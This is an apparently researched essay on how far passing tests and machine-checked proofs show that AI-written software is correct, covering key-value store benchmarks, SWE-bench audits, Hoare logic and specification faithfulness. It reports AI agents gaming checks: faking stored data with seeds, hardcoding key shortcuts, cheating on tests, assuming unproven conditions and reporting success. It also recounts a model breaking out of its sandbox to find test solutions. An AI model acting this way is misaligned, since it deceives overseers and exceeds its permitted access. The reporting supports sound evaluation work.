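The best-known recent case of a worthless program passing its tests comes from the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*, Liu, Krentsel and colleagues (2026) had AI agents build key-value stores, simple databases that save a value under a key and return it on request. The group chose these partly because the oracle problem almost disappears. A read is correct if it returns exactly the bytes last saved under that key.

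After about 12 rounds without progress, one run's reported speed rose sixfold, and the new program passed the correctness checks. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that answered read requests.

The benchmark generated its test values with a formula, from the key and a small starting number called a seed. The agent's program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value on every read. The answers matched every time, and the program was fast because everything it stored fitted in memory. But real data, such as a customer's address or a photograph, can't be recalculated from a formula, so the program would have been useless for storing it.

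*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a later analysis of the same case, finds two separate faults. The written requirements left out that the store must keep whatever values users supply, presumably because any engineer would have taken this for granted. The test values were also predictable, though real ones need not be. Liu and colleagues recommend test values with randomness that the agent can't reconstruct, and checks such as restarting the store to see whether the data survive.

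The reviewer looked at the code because a sixfold gain seemed implausible, a judgment that takes experience with databases. The same trick with a gain of 10 percent might well have gone unnoticed. Something similar happened on a workload from a Chinese photo service, where Claude Code, running without the group's extra safeguards, stored only the beginning of each value and recalculated the rest.

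### When the author can see the tests

An AI agent that sees the tests, or gets repeated feedback from them, can break all three assumptions behind the 3/n bound. The simplest way is to write a program that contains a table of the 3,000 test inputs and their expected results. The program passes every test but may fail on every other input, so its failure rate could be close to 100 percent even though the formula gives a bound of 0.1 percent.

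Agents have found subtler versions of this. In one of the Berkeley tests, which used recorded traffic from Meta, the keys were consecutive whole numbers. A normal store uses a calculation called a hash function to turn any key into a storage position. The agent skipped this step and used the number itself as the position, which fails for keys made of text or widely spaced numbers. A test that shuffled the keys in an order hidden from the agent exposed the shortcut, and the replacement without it was 17 percent slower. Because each speed test lasted only 30 seconds, none of the programs reclaimed used space, and several would have shut down once their storage filled up.

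The assumption that tests are independent can fail just as badly. Once the database program contained the benchmark's formula, passing one read meant passing all of them, so a billion reads gave little more evidence than one. Repeated attempts cause a different problem. If a suite has 300 random tests, a program with a bug that affects 1 percent of inputs has about a 5 percent chance of passing. If an agent writes 60 versions, each with a different bug of that size, the chance that at least one passes is about 95 percent. Someone who sees only the version that passed would calculate, with high but unfounded confidence, that its failure rate is below 1 percent. Training a model to pass tests has the same effect on a larger scale, because it favours whatever passes.

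An agent can also try to pass a test by finding the solutions or tampering with the tests. According to *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 broke out of its sandbox and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test's solutions. Tampering with the tests is a more common worry, and the evidence on how often agents do it is mixed. *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?* (Mawer, 2026) cites a Harvard preprint in which 94 percent of agents cheated once they had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Mawer then planted an approved cheat in a code repository and ran Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, but it never removed it either, so the tests would have kept passing for the wrong reason.

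Testers can recover much of what they have lost by drawing fresh inputs after the program is finished and keeping them from whoever wrote it. Large numbers of tests can then catch bugs that a human reader could not. Another shortcut in the Berkeley project corrupted data about once in 225 million reads, a rate that Liu and colleagues consider too low for code review to catch, but the tests caught it. A store serving a million reads a second would hit the bug roughly every four minutes. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate that high takes about 675 million clean reads. The group's longest run made up to 1.07 billion checks. If the checks were independent, a run of that length would miss such a bug less than 1 percent of the time.

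### Passing tests and passing review

The most direct evidence on whether tests can replace reviewers comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task gives an AI model a real problem report and the project's code from that time. The model must write a fix without seeing the tests, most of which come from the developers who originally solved the problem.

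In a comparison published in March 2026, four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 AI-written fixes, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written fixes that the projects had accepted years earlier. They were not told which were which. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the human fixes, so expert judgement is a noisy standard. Even after an adjustment for that noise, they would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests.

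Some of these rejections were about style, which the tests were not meant to measure. In others, the fix didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and only those cases count against the tests. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt, with no chance to respond to reviewers' comments, so the share rejected could be quite different today. The comparison is stronger evidence that tests and reviewers measure different things than it is of the current quality of AI-written code.

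Weak tests explain part of the gap. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* cites a 2025 finding by Wang, Pradel and Liu that 7.8 percent of the fixes the benchmark counted as correct fail the developers' own tests. The benchmark evidently had not run all the available tests.

Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious faults in 59.4 percent of them. In 35.5 percent, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests passed only if the fix included a function named "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the task. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the task.

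Those 138 tasks were the ones most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4 percent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 tasks, or about 16 percent of the full 500, and three experts had approved every one of the 500 in 2024. The maintainers in the March comparison also reviewed fixes that had failed the tests on 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected valid work. The results probably differ because the two groups examined different tasks.

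Some models passed the faulty tests anyway. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. The tests for one task required a setting called "edit_only" that the task didn't mention, and the model's written reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. The model had learned about the setting in training. Passing that task is evidence of memory, but anyone reading only the score would take it for skill. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, now labels its page for the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, "Flawed".

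OpenAI had recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because a second audit found that about 30 percent of the benchmark's 731 tasks were also broken. Models had gone from passing 23.3 percent of the tasks to 80.3 percent in eight months, so they must have passed some of the broken ones.

The second audit used two separate reviews, one by AI agents with a researcher making the final decision, and one by a panel of five engineers per task. The reviews disagreed most about tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass, which is the fault that matters most when deciding whether to trust a passed test suite. This was the main fault in 4.1 percent of tasks according to the agent-assisted review, and in 9.4 percent according to the engineers.

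### What a non-expert can take from a green run

When all the tests pass, a person who can't read the code can still learn that the program works on the inputs in the suite, provided the expected results are right. If old tests still pass after a change, the change hasn't broken the behaviour those tests cover. If somebody drew the inputs at random from real use after the program was finished, and could judge the results reliably, the non-expert can also divide 3 by the number of tests to get an approximate upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence.

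Much of what a passed test suite shows depends on procedure, which people can check without understanding the program. They can ask where the test inputs came from and whether the program's author, human or AI, saw them or got feedback from them. It is harder to check whether the expected results are right. For a program that calculates drug doses, the person to ask is a pharmacist, who may not know any programming.

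The limits of testing are not a reason to simply go back to reading all the code. *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* describes a workflow with heavy testing and no code review that produced much better software than any review-based workflow its author had seen. The workflow relies on fuzzing, which is running a program on many generated inputs to provoke failures. A sceptic who tried it with Claude quickly found several kinds of bug worth fixing. *Skills for the future software profession* (Roychoudhury, Kang and Ray, 2026) summarises two meetings of researchers and engineers who were also pessimistic about review, because developers increasingly accept AI-written code without looking at it closely.

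Neither source suggests that expertise has become unnecessary. The advocate of fuzzing spent ten years at a company with unusually good testing, and Roychoudhury and colleagues expect engineers to spend their effort judging whether tests and specifications express what people want. More AI reviewers don't remove that work if they all start from the same incomplete requirements. At Berkeley, people spent most of their effort deciding which assumptions were intended, which checks were missing and which speed gains were cheats.

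That last decision can depend on facts that are in neither the code nor the tests. The store that used whole numbers as storage positions would lose data for most customers. But if a customer's keys will always be consecutive whole numbers, Liu and colleagues would accept the shortcut as a legitimate optimisation, as long as somebody writes that condition into the specification.

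## What a proof about a program shows

For the Berkeley database that used each key as a storage position, a proof could cover every set of keys that are consecutive whole numbers. That condition would be part of the result, so a customer whose keys are email addresses would get no guarantee.

### Hoare triples

Computer scientists write such results in a notation that Tony Hoare introduced in 1969. A Hoare triple has the form

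{P} C {Q}

where C is a piece of code, and P and Q are statements about its variables. It means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. One true triple is {x ≥ 0} x := x + 1 {x ≥ 1}, where ":=" means "becomes". Code that runs forever makes every triple true, since it never reaches the end, so verifiers such as Dafny also ask for a proof that the code stops.

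The program below adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The "requires" line is its precondition and the "ensures" line is its postcondition.

```
requires n ≥ 0
ensures  s = n(n + 1)/2

i := 0
s := 0
while i < n
    invariant s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n
    i := i + 1
    s := s + i
```

The invariant is a hint from the programmer, a fact that is true before the loop starts and after every pass. A verifier can't run the loop for every possible n. Instead it uses the invariant to replace the loop with three conditions about numbers:

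1. The invariant is true at the start, when i and s are both 0. This requires 0 = (0 × 1)/2, which is plain arithmetic, and 0 ≤ n, which is the precondition.
2. Each pass keeps the invariant true. If s = i(i + 1)/2 and i < n, then s + (i + 1) = (i + 1)(i + 2)/2 and i + 1 ≤ n.
3. The postcondition is true when the loop stops. At that point i is no longer less than n, and the invariant gives i ≤ n, so i equals n and s = n(n + 1)/2.

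The verifier gets these conditions by working backwards through the code. For example, to find what must be true before the line s := s + i, it takes what must be true afterwards and replaces s with s + i. It can also confirm that the loop stops, because n − i gets smaller on each pass and never falls below 0.

An automatic solver then searches for numbers that break each condition. If it can show that none exist, the program is correct for every n. Suppose the programmer had left "i ≤ n" out of the invariant. The solver might report that i = 5, n = 3 and s = 15 break the third condition, since s should be 6. The program never reaches those values, so the code is fine and only the hint was too weak. A rejection from a program verifier is therefore hard to interpret, because the code may be wrong, the hints may be inadequate, or the solver may have run out of time.

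Writing good hints used to be specialist work. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) acknowledges that doing so requires a knowledge of logic that most software developers lack. Proof assistants required even more. In CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, the proofs are eight times as long as the compiler.

### Ideal numbers and 32-bit numbers

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the entry, and repeating. If low and high mark the ends of the part that remains, the middle is at (low + high)/2, rounded down. A proof that binary search works relies on this position being between low and high, which is true for any whole numbers with low ≤ high.

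Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, which limits them to values from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In languages such as Java, a sum above the maximum wraps around to the bottom of the range. If low is 1,500,000,000 and high is 2,000,000,000, their sum should be 3,500,000,000, but the machine in effect subtracts 2³² (4,294,967,296) and gets −794,967,296. Half of that is −397,483,648, and no list has an entry at that position.

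In *Programming Pearls*, a popular book of the 1980s, Jon Bentley argued carefully that a binary search program was correct. In 2006 Joshua Bloch pointed out that Bentley's program had a bug, and that the version Bloch had written for Java's standard library had contained the same bug for about nine years. Both programs calculated the midpoint as (low + high)/2, and in a very large list low + high can exceed the largest integer the program can store. Few people had lists of more than a billion entries, so hardly anyone ran into the bug. Calculating low + (high − low)/2 instead keeps every value within range.

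Bentley's reasoning was correct for whole numbers with no upper limit. A proof about a program always depends on a formal model, a mathematical description of the machine, and here the model left out the machine's upper limit on integers. A verifier that includes the limit would add the condition low + high ≤ 2,147,483,647, and the solver would find numbers like those above that violate it.

Formal models can also be wrong about much more than arithmetic. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Claude had to write a formal model of etcd, a database that runs across several computers. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the algorithm etcd is based on, which passed every check but had little to do with etcd's actual code. Across leading AI systems, such models scored close to 100 percent for correct syntax but only about 46 percent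 for agreement with the real program. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but their point holds regardless. If an AI system leaves out an error case while translating a program into Lean, no proof about the translation will reveal the omission.

One remedy is to test the formal model against the program before proving anything. In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had AI agents copy parts of the standard Python interpreter into Lean line by line, including the way its numbers wrap around past 2⁶⁴. The agents then compared the results of each copy and the real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. By November, 4,071 functions, about 16 percent of the interpreter, had passed this test and a review by a second agent. The work produced 418 bug reports, about 55 of which describe ways to crash Python or corrupt its memory. The proofs about these functions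 cover every input, but the evidence that the Lean copies match the real code still comes from tests.

### Fetzer's objection

In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer agreed with DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis that program verification could not deliver what its supporters promised, but thought they had picked the wrong reason. His own argument applies even to a flawless proof that everyone has read:

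1. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its premises. It can't show that the premises are true.
2. People use the word "program" for two different things. One is a text with instructions for an abstract machine, which exists only as a definition. The other is something inside a physical computer, where it causes electrical events.
3. For an abstract machine, premises about what each instruction does are true by definition, so a proof can settle what the program will do.
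4. For a physical computer, those premises are claims about the world. Observation and experiment can support them but can't make them certain.

Fetzer concluded that no proof can guarantee what a program will do when a real computer runs it. His argument applies even to better formal models. Even if a verifier described 32-bit addition perfectly, somebody would still have to find out whether a particular chip adds that way.

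The article caused an uproar. Ten computer scientists, several of them prominent in verification, complained in a joint letter that Fetzer had attacked a caricature, since people in the field knew that their proofs were about formal models. William Bevier, Michael Smith and William Young replied that formal models could describe much lower levels of a system than Fetzer's readers might suppose. Their company was verifying a compiler, a small operating system and the design of a processor, so that the remaining assumptions would be about simple electronic parts. John Dobson and Brian Randell were more sympathetic to Fetzer and thought the field's public image went beyond what its members privately believed.

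Fetzer's argument seems right, and the joint letter more or less accepts its conclusion. But the argument is weaker than it sounds because it applies to everything that runs on a machine, including a pocket calculator multiplying 83 by 97. It shows that some premise will always lack a proof, but not how often such premises are false. People deciding whether to rely on verified software need to know that, and they can learn something about it by looking for bugs in the software.

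### Bugs in verified programs

The C compiler CompCert comes with a machine-checked proof that the machine code it produces does what the C program requires. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah generated random C programs, compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. They found more than 325 new bugs. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recalls that they found none in CompCert's verified optimisation stages, but did find some in its front end, which had no proof.

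In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to keep data consistent. They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven were in the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, three in specifications and two in the verification tools.

In early 2026, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and proved in Lean that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. A Claude agent received the code without the theorems or documentation, so that it wouldn't learn the code was verified and give up. It ran the program more than 105 million times over about 19 hours. It found no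 memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs elsewhere.

One bug was in the part of lean-zip that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. A 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes makes the program request more memory than the computer has, and crash. The other bug was in Lean's runtime. When a program requests n bytes of memory, the runtime adds 24 for its own use. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then sets aside 23 bytes and copies a file of any length into them, which is the kind of error attackers look for. The midpoint bug is the same mistake, but this one was in the trusted base, which no proof about lean-zip could cover.

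These bugs were all in ordinary software or in specifications, at the boundary of what somebody had proved, and none was in a physical machine. People who test software would rarely notice a hardware fault, so the absence of hardware faults here is not strong evidence that Fetzer's worry is unimportant. But the location of the bugs does suggest that a reviewer of a verified program should start by asking which parts have no proof.

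### From short functions to whole libraries

Until recently, proofs took too much work for most projects. According to Tolmach and Klaus, experts spent years on the specification of the operating-system kernel seL4 before any proof mattered, though the kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C.

In *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (September 2025), Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues measured how well AI models could write code together with a proof that it meets a given specification. They called this vericoding. One task is to add two binary numbers. The precondition is that both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, and the postcondition is that the result does too and equals their sum. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the success rate was 82 percent in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model solved about 18 percent in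 Lean. Verus was harder than Dafny partly because its proofs have to account for the limits of machine numbers, which caused the midpoint bug.

Those figures are now out of date. Most of the tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and each model usually had five attempts. A few months later, agents completed lean-zip in Lean, the language with the worst results. A less dated finding comes from a sample of successful solutions that Bursuc and colleagues inspected, in which about 9 percent had specifications that were too weak and another 15 percent had specifications that translated the original poorly. In those cases the AI model had solved the task it was given, and a better model would have done the same.

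The largest effort so far came in October 2026, when Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with the verification company Theorem. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines for the proof assistant Rocq. The proof for a program of 18,000 machine instructions took roughly 600,000 lines, or 33 lines per instruction.

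The property is only that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Anthropic and Theorem took this expected outcome from 239 fuzz tests, each of which targets one entry point of a library, and stated it for all inputs under 64 MB.

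The proofs hold for a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with one thread and a fixed amount of memory. They are about compiled code, so a faulty compiler can't undermine them, which was the weakness Donaldson's audiences kept asking about. But most computers don't use RISC-V processors, so someone who uses one of these libraries on an ordinary laptop is running different machine code, which the proofs don't cover. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86 processors, which are more common than RISC-V and harder to model. Leip believes it is the first published proof of its kind.

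OpenNET reports that, while searching for proofs, Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to change a library before it could prove anything, the proof presumably covers the changed version, so users need that version to benefit.

A library that turned every photograph upside down could pass all 239 proofs if no assertion in the tests compared the picture with the original. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), published in December, studies such errors. It defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the unwritten rules for how software should work, and observes that they rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with AI models, and the simplest worked best.

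### Software that has to follow a standard

Besides not crashing, cryptographic software has to follow a published standard exactly, or it can't exchange messages with other programs. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a collection of security software that AI agents wrote in SPARK, a restricted form of the programming language Ada for critical systems. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, used agents based first on an OpenAI model and then on Claude. The agents wrote the code, specifications, proof hints and tests, while SPARK's verifier checked the proofs and returned errors for the agents to fix. A human supervisor gave general directions but wrote no code or proofs for these programs.

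The collection has 77,700 lines of code, and the verifier proved 49,280 conditions like the three for the adding program. About 5,000 of these conditions belong to a data structure that people wrote. The proofs vary widely in strength. For the hash functions, the AES encryption method and the X25519 method of agreeing on keys, they show that the code computes the correct result, as defined by a mathematical description. For the newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, and for most of the networking code, they show only that no run-time error will occur, such as an overflow or a read outside a list. Checking for such errors would have caught the midpoint bug.

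Four other kinds of check found what the proofs had missed.

**Test vectors** are inputs that come with the correct outputs, usually from the body that publishes the standard. FrodoKEM, one of the methods designed to resist quantum computers, comes in several sizes. The agent's program packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest size. All the proofs succeeded, and the program passed the test vectors for the smallest size. The test vectors for the larger sizes exposed the mistake. Philipp describes this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. It might be better to call the specification incomplete, since the proofs for FrodoKEM covered only run-time errors.

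**Other people's programs.** SSH is a standard for secure connections between computers. Each side calculates the encryption keys by hashing four values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. The verifier accepted the code because nobody had specified the order. When the agent's program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used program that people had written independently, the opening exchange succeeded because it doesn't use these keys, but the first encrypted message failed. Two copies of the agent's program would have communicated without error, because both would have made the same swap. The main theorem about lean-zip has a similar weakness, since a decompressor can still recover the original data if it and the compressor get the file format wrong in the same way.

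A program can compute the right answer and still take slightly longer when part of a secret key is 1 instead of 0, which may let an attacker work out the key. A proof about outputs doesn't rule this out. Philipp added two tools that measure timing to look for such differences, and required the agents' code to pass both.

In an early version, the agent could not prove some conditions, so it used a command that tells the verifier to assume them, and then reported success. After a person noticed, Philipp prohibited this use of the command, but the agent began to exclude code from verification in many places instead. Exclusions can't be banned entirely, because code that communicates with the operating system has to be excluded. Limiting them therefore depends on written instructions to the agent and on people reading the result.

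The agents also wrote many of the tests, and Philipp did not audit them separately. An agent that misreads a standard can repeat the mistake in its code, tests and specification. OpenSSH was a valuable check because its developers had read the standard independently.

### The work left for people

FrodoKEM took about six hours of supervision. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, for a comparable program and proof, which is 40 times as long. Philipp lowers the ratio to 20 after counting the time spent reviewing and preparing instructions for the agents. The exact ratio means little because it comes from a single comparison, but only a very large error would eliminate the time saving.

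The supervisor spent the remaining hours on tasks that require an expert, including comparing the specifications with the cryptographic standards and recognising when an agent was evading a check. When the automatic solvers couldn't settle two conditions, the supervisor moved the agent to the proof assistant Isabelle, where the agent wrote the proofs itself. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes a similar role, in which Claude Code completed many difficult proof steps alone but needed a human "project manager" for the whole. Its author nevertheless expects that theorem proving will eventually not require experts.

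The 123 libraries come closest to that future. Nobody had to understand XML or image formats to state that a program exits normally, and the fuzz tests already identified the entry points. The work that required expertise was the formal model of the processor and of Linux, which specialists can build once and use for every library. Anthropic has published parts of this trusted base and invited others to check it. Leip's project also depends on expert guidance and aims to produce a framework that people can reuse.

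Someone needed to notice that lean-zip's archive reader had no theorems about it. This takes some knowledge of security, because files from strangers are an obvious way to attack a program, but no skill in Lean. In the Python project, only people who know what Python's users rely on can decide whether odd behaviour revealed by a proof is a bug, because Python has no precise written definition.

Philipp proposes that standards bodies publish specifications that verifiers can read, alongside the usual text and test vectors. The swapped values in SSH and the FrodoKEM mistake would then each have caused a proof to fail. Cryptographers would still have to compare the formal version with the text, but they could do it once for each standard instead of once for each program.

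## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A specification is faithful if it means what the people who wanted it intended. Philipp proposes that cryptographers compare a standard with its formal version, which would check faithfulness. We can also ask whether the formal statement of any theorem that a proof assistant accepts is faithful, and people easily confuse this question with two others.

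### Three questions about one paper

Suppose a mathematician publishes a paper containing a claim and a written proof, along with Lean code containing a formal statement and a formal proof. Readers may ask whether the formal proof proves the formal statement, which Lean's kernel can check. They may ask whether the formal statement expresses the claim, which is the question of faithfulness. They may also ask whether the formal proof follows the written one, in which case checking it in Lean has in effect checked the written proof too.

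Lean can accept a formal proof even though the written proof it was translated from is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give the example of the expression x³ − x² − x + 1, which is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a written proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The written proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

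This happens because AI systems usually revise a formal proof until Lean accepts it. If the written argument contains an error, the system can succeed only by replacing that part. It may also replace a correct argument with one that is easier to write in Lean.

In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that a smooth fluid flow governed by the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in a finite time. Bastounis and colleagues found differences between the paper and its accompanying Lean code, which together form one of the best-known AI proofs. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution to an auxiliary equation using m + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest theorem in the Lean code requires m + 5.

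The extra derivative comes from a different way of showing that an infinite series, with one term for each frequency k, has a finite sum. Solving the auxiliary equation can multiply a term by about 1 + |k|. Four extra derivatives divide it by about (1 + |k|)⁴, leaving 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is small enough for the sum to be finite in two dimensions. The Lean code uses a more general result that needs terms of about 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, so it has to assume one more derivative. Elsewhere, the code uses a different method to bound a term involving pressure, and its bound is hard to compare with the paper's.

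Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper contains an error. They object that Lean has not checked the paper's own argument. A mathematician who wants to reuse the lemma with m + 4 derivatives still has to check that page by hand. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can ignore the mismatch, as long as the formal statement is faithful to the theorem.

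### How a formal statement goes wrong

The simplest error is to leave out a requirement. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sorting a list. Suppose the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input.

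The sorting specification is vacuous, meaning that worthless work satisfies it. A specification can also be unfaithful without being vacuous. In another example from Amster and colleagues, the request is to remove the first element of a list, but the formal version describes removing the last. For the input 1, 2, 3 it allows only 1, 2, so it is as strict as the correct specification but wrong. In both examples, a verifier would approve a program that meets the specification.

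Errors can also come from a definition or a range that differs slightly from the intended one. On Xena, Buzzard gives a two-line example in Lean stating that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This mistake is fairly harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, and anyone who tries will soon discover that it is false. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone had excluded 0 but also restricted n to multiples of 4, the statement would be true and much easier to prove. It follows from the case n = 4, which Fermat proved. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who read the statement would notice that most of the theorem was missing.

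Another kind of failure occurs when a formal statement is true only because its assumptions can't all be true. Similarly, a rule that the doors unlock whenever the fire alarm sounds is true of any building whose alarm never sounds. *Bounded Loops* (2026) credits Beer and colleagues with describing this problem for automatic verification in 2001, and notes that commercial tools for checking formal models now routinely look for it.

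In a proof assistant, contradictory assumptions make every conclusion provable. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a Lean version of a formula from the DLMF, a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The formula is about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals, functions used in optics. The Lean version assumed that a list of these zeros was complete, which contradicted another assumption about their order, so the proof established nothing about the zeros. A translation of the formal statement back into English had looked faithful, and someone found the problem only by reviewing the proof.

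In a program's specification, the same error is a precondition that excludes the inputs people care about. Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Type-checking*, wrote such a specification on purpose. Its postcondition accepted every correct output in their tests and rejected every incorrect one, but its precondition accepted none of the inputs the program had to handle, so a program could meet the specification and still do anything with those inputs.

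Finally, a formal statement can be accurate but express less than the paper announces. Among the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October, paper 194 claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Buzzard found that the main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. He calls this an impressive achievement in itself.

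By Buzzard's count, 290 of the OpenAI results came with Lean code, and in around 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company released the manuscripts while some of the formalizations were unfinished. The code in these cases may well compile and pass every kernel, so a reader who hears that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily overestimate how much of it has been verified.

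### Statements that depend on thousands of lines

Buzzard thinks a mathematician who knows Lean can usually tell easily whether a formal statement matches the informal one. The exceptions tend to be statements that use concepts Mathlib doesn't yet contain. One is the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. In November 2026 somebody submitted a formal statement of it to Google DeepMind's public collection of conjectures. That statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib, and an error in one of the definitions could turn the conjecture into a different problem.

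Another exception is the classification of the finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups, into several infinite families and 26 sporadic groups that fall outside them. The AI company Axiom recently announced a Lean proof of the classification. The file that states the theorem imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the statement means. Most of the sporadic groups are not in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked their definitions carefully, and he thinks that by far the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's code proves it.

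A proof is some evidence that the formal statement says what was meant, because some mistakes in the definitions would make the statement false. For example, if the definition of the monster, the largest sporadic group, described some other group by mistake, the monster would be missing from the list. The theorem would then be false, and nobody could have proved it. But a proof does not rule out mistakes that leave the statement true. If the definition of one infinite family were so broad that it included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and nearly worthless. A reader of the 5,600 lines would therefore do well to look first for definitions that are too broad.

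### Measuring AI-written specifications

Several studies from 2026 measured how often AI models write faithful specifications for programs. Their figures differ widely, partly because they judged faithfulness in different ways.

In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write Dafny programs for the 164 short tasks in HumanEval, a common benchmark. The model made ten attempts at each task, using prompts from an earlier project by other researchers. Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs, but 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no postcondition. Dafny had confirmed only that these programs were well formed and would stop, not that their answers were right.

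The programs were mostly fine, since 92.6 percent of all attempts passed the benchmark's basic tests. The postconditions were probably missing because the worked example in the prompt didn't have one either. The example listed some expected results, which Dafny assumes during verification and tests only when the program runs. The mistake was reporting 99.1 percent as a success rate for verification.

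Vempaty and colleagues emphasise a more extreme figure. Only 1.9 percent of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to something defined in the separate specification file. This figure probably makes the problem look worse than it is because, as they acknowledge, a postcondition can be meaningful without such a reference.

Their own system requires the reference, but its specifications still had gaps. On two sets of tasks for the programming language Rust, 11.5 percent of 1,080 fully verified programs in one set and 14.8 percent of 1,545 in the other failed hidden tests. A program that meets a faithful specification should pass such tests, so the specifications were probably at fault, although errors in the tests or in the translation from Dafny to Rust could also be responsible. They then checked the specifications of 1,316 verified programs that had passed the tests. Only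 535 of the specifications, or 41 percent, passed checks that included accepting correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones. Many correct programs therefore had specifications that would also have accepted incorrect programs.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *VerusEval*, trying four systems for generating verified Rust code on 762 tasks. The five models they used, including GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, are now well behind the best. One task is to find the shortest list in a collection. The AI-written specification required the result to be as short as the shortest list but didn't require it to be in the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], it would allow the answer [9].

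The verifier accepted about half of the 13,716 attempts. Wang and colleagues checked 7,081 of the accepted specifications in three ways. They looked for preconditions that are never true and postconditions that are always true, ran test cases, and tried to prove each specification equivalent to a reference specification for the task.

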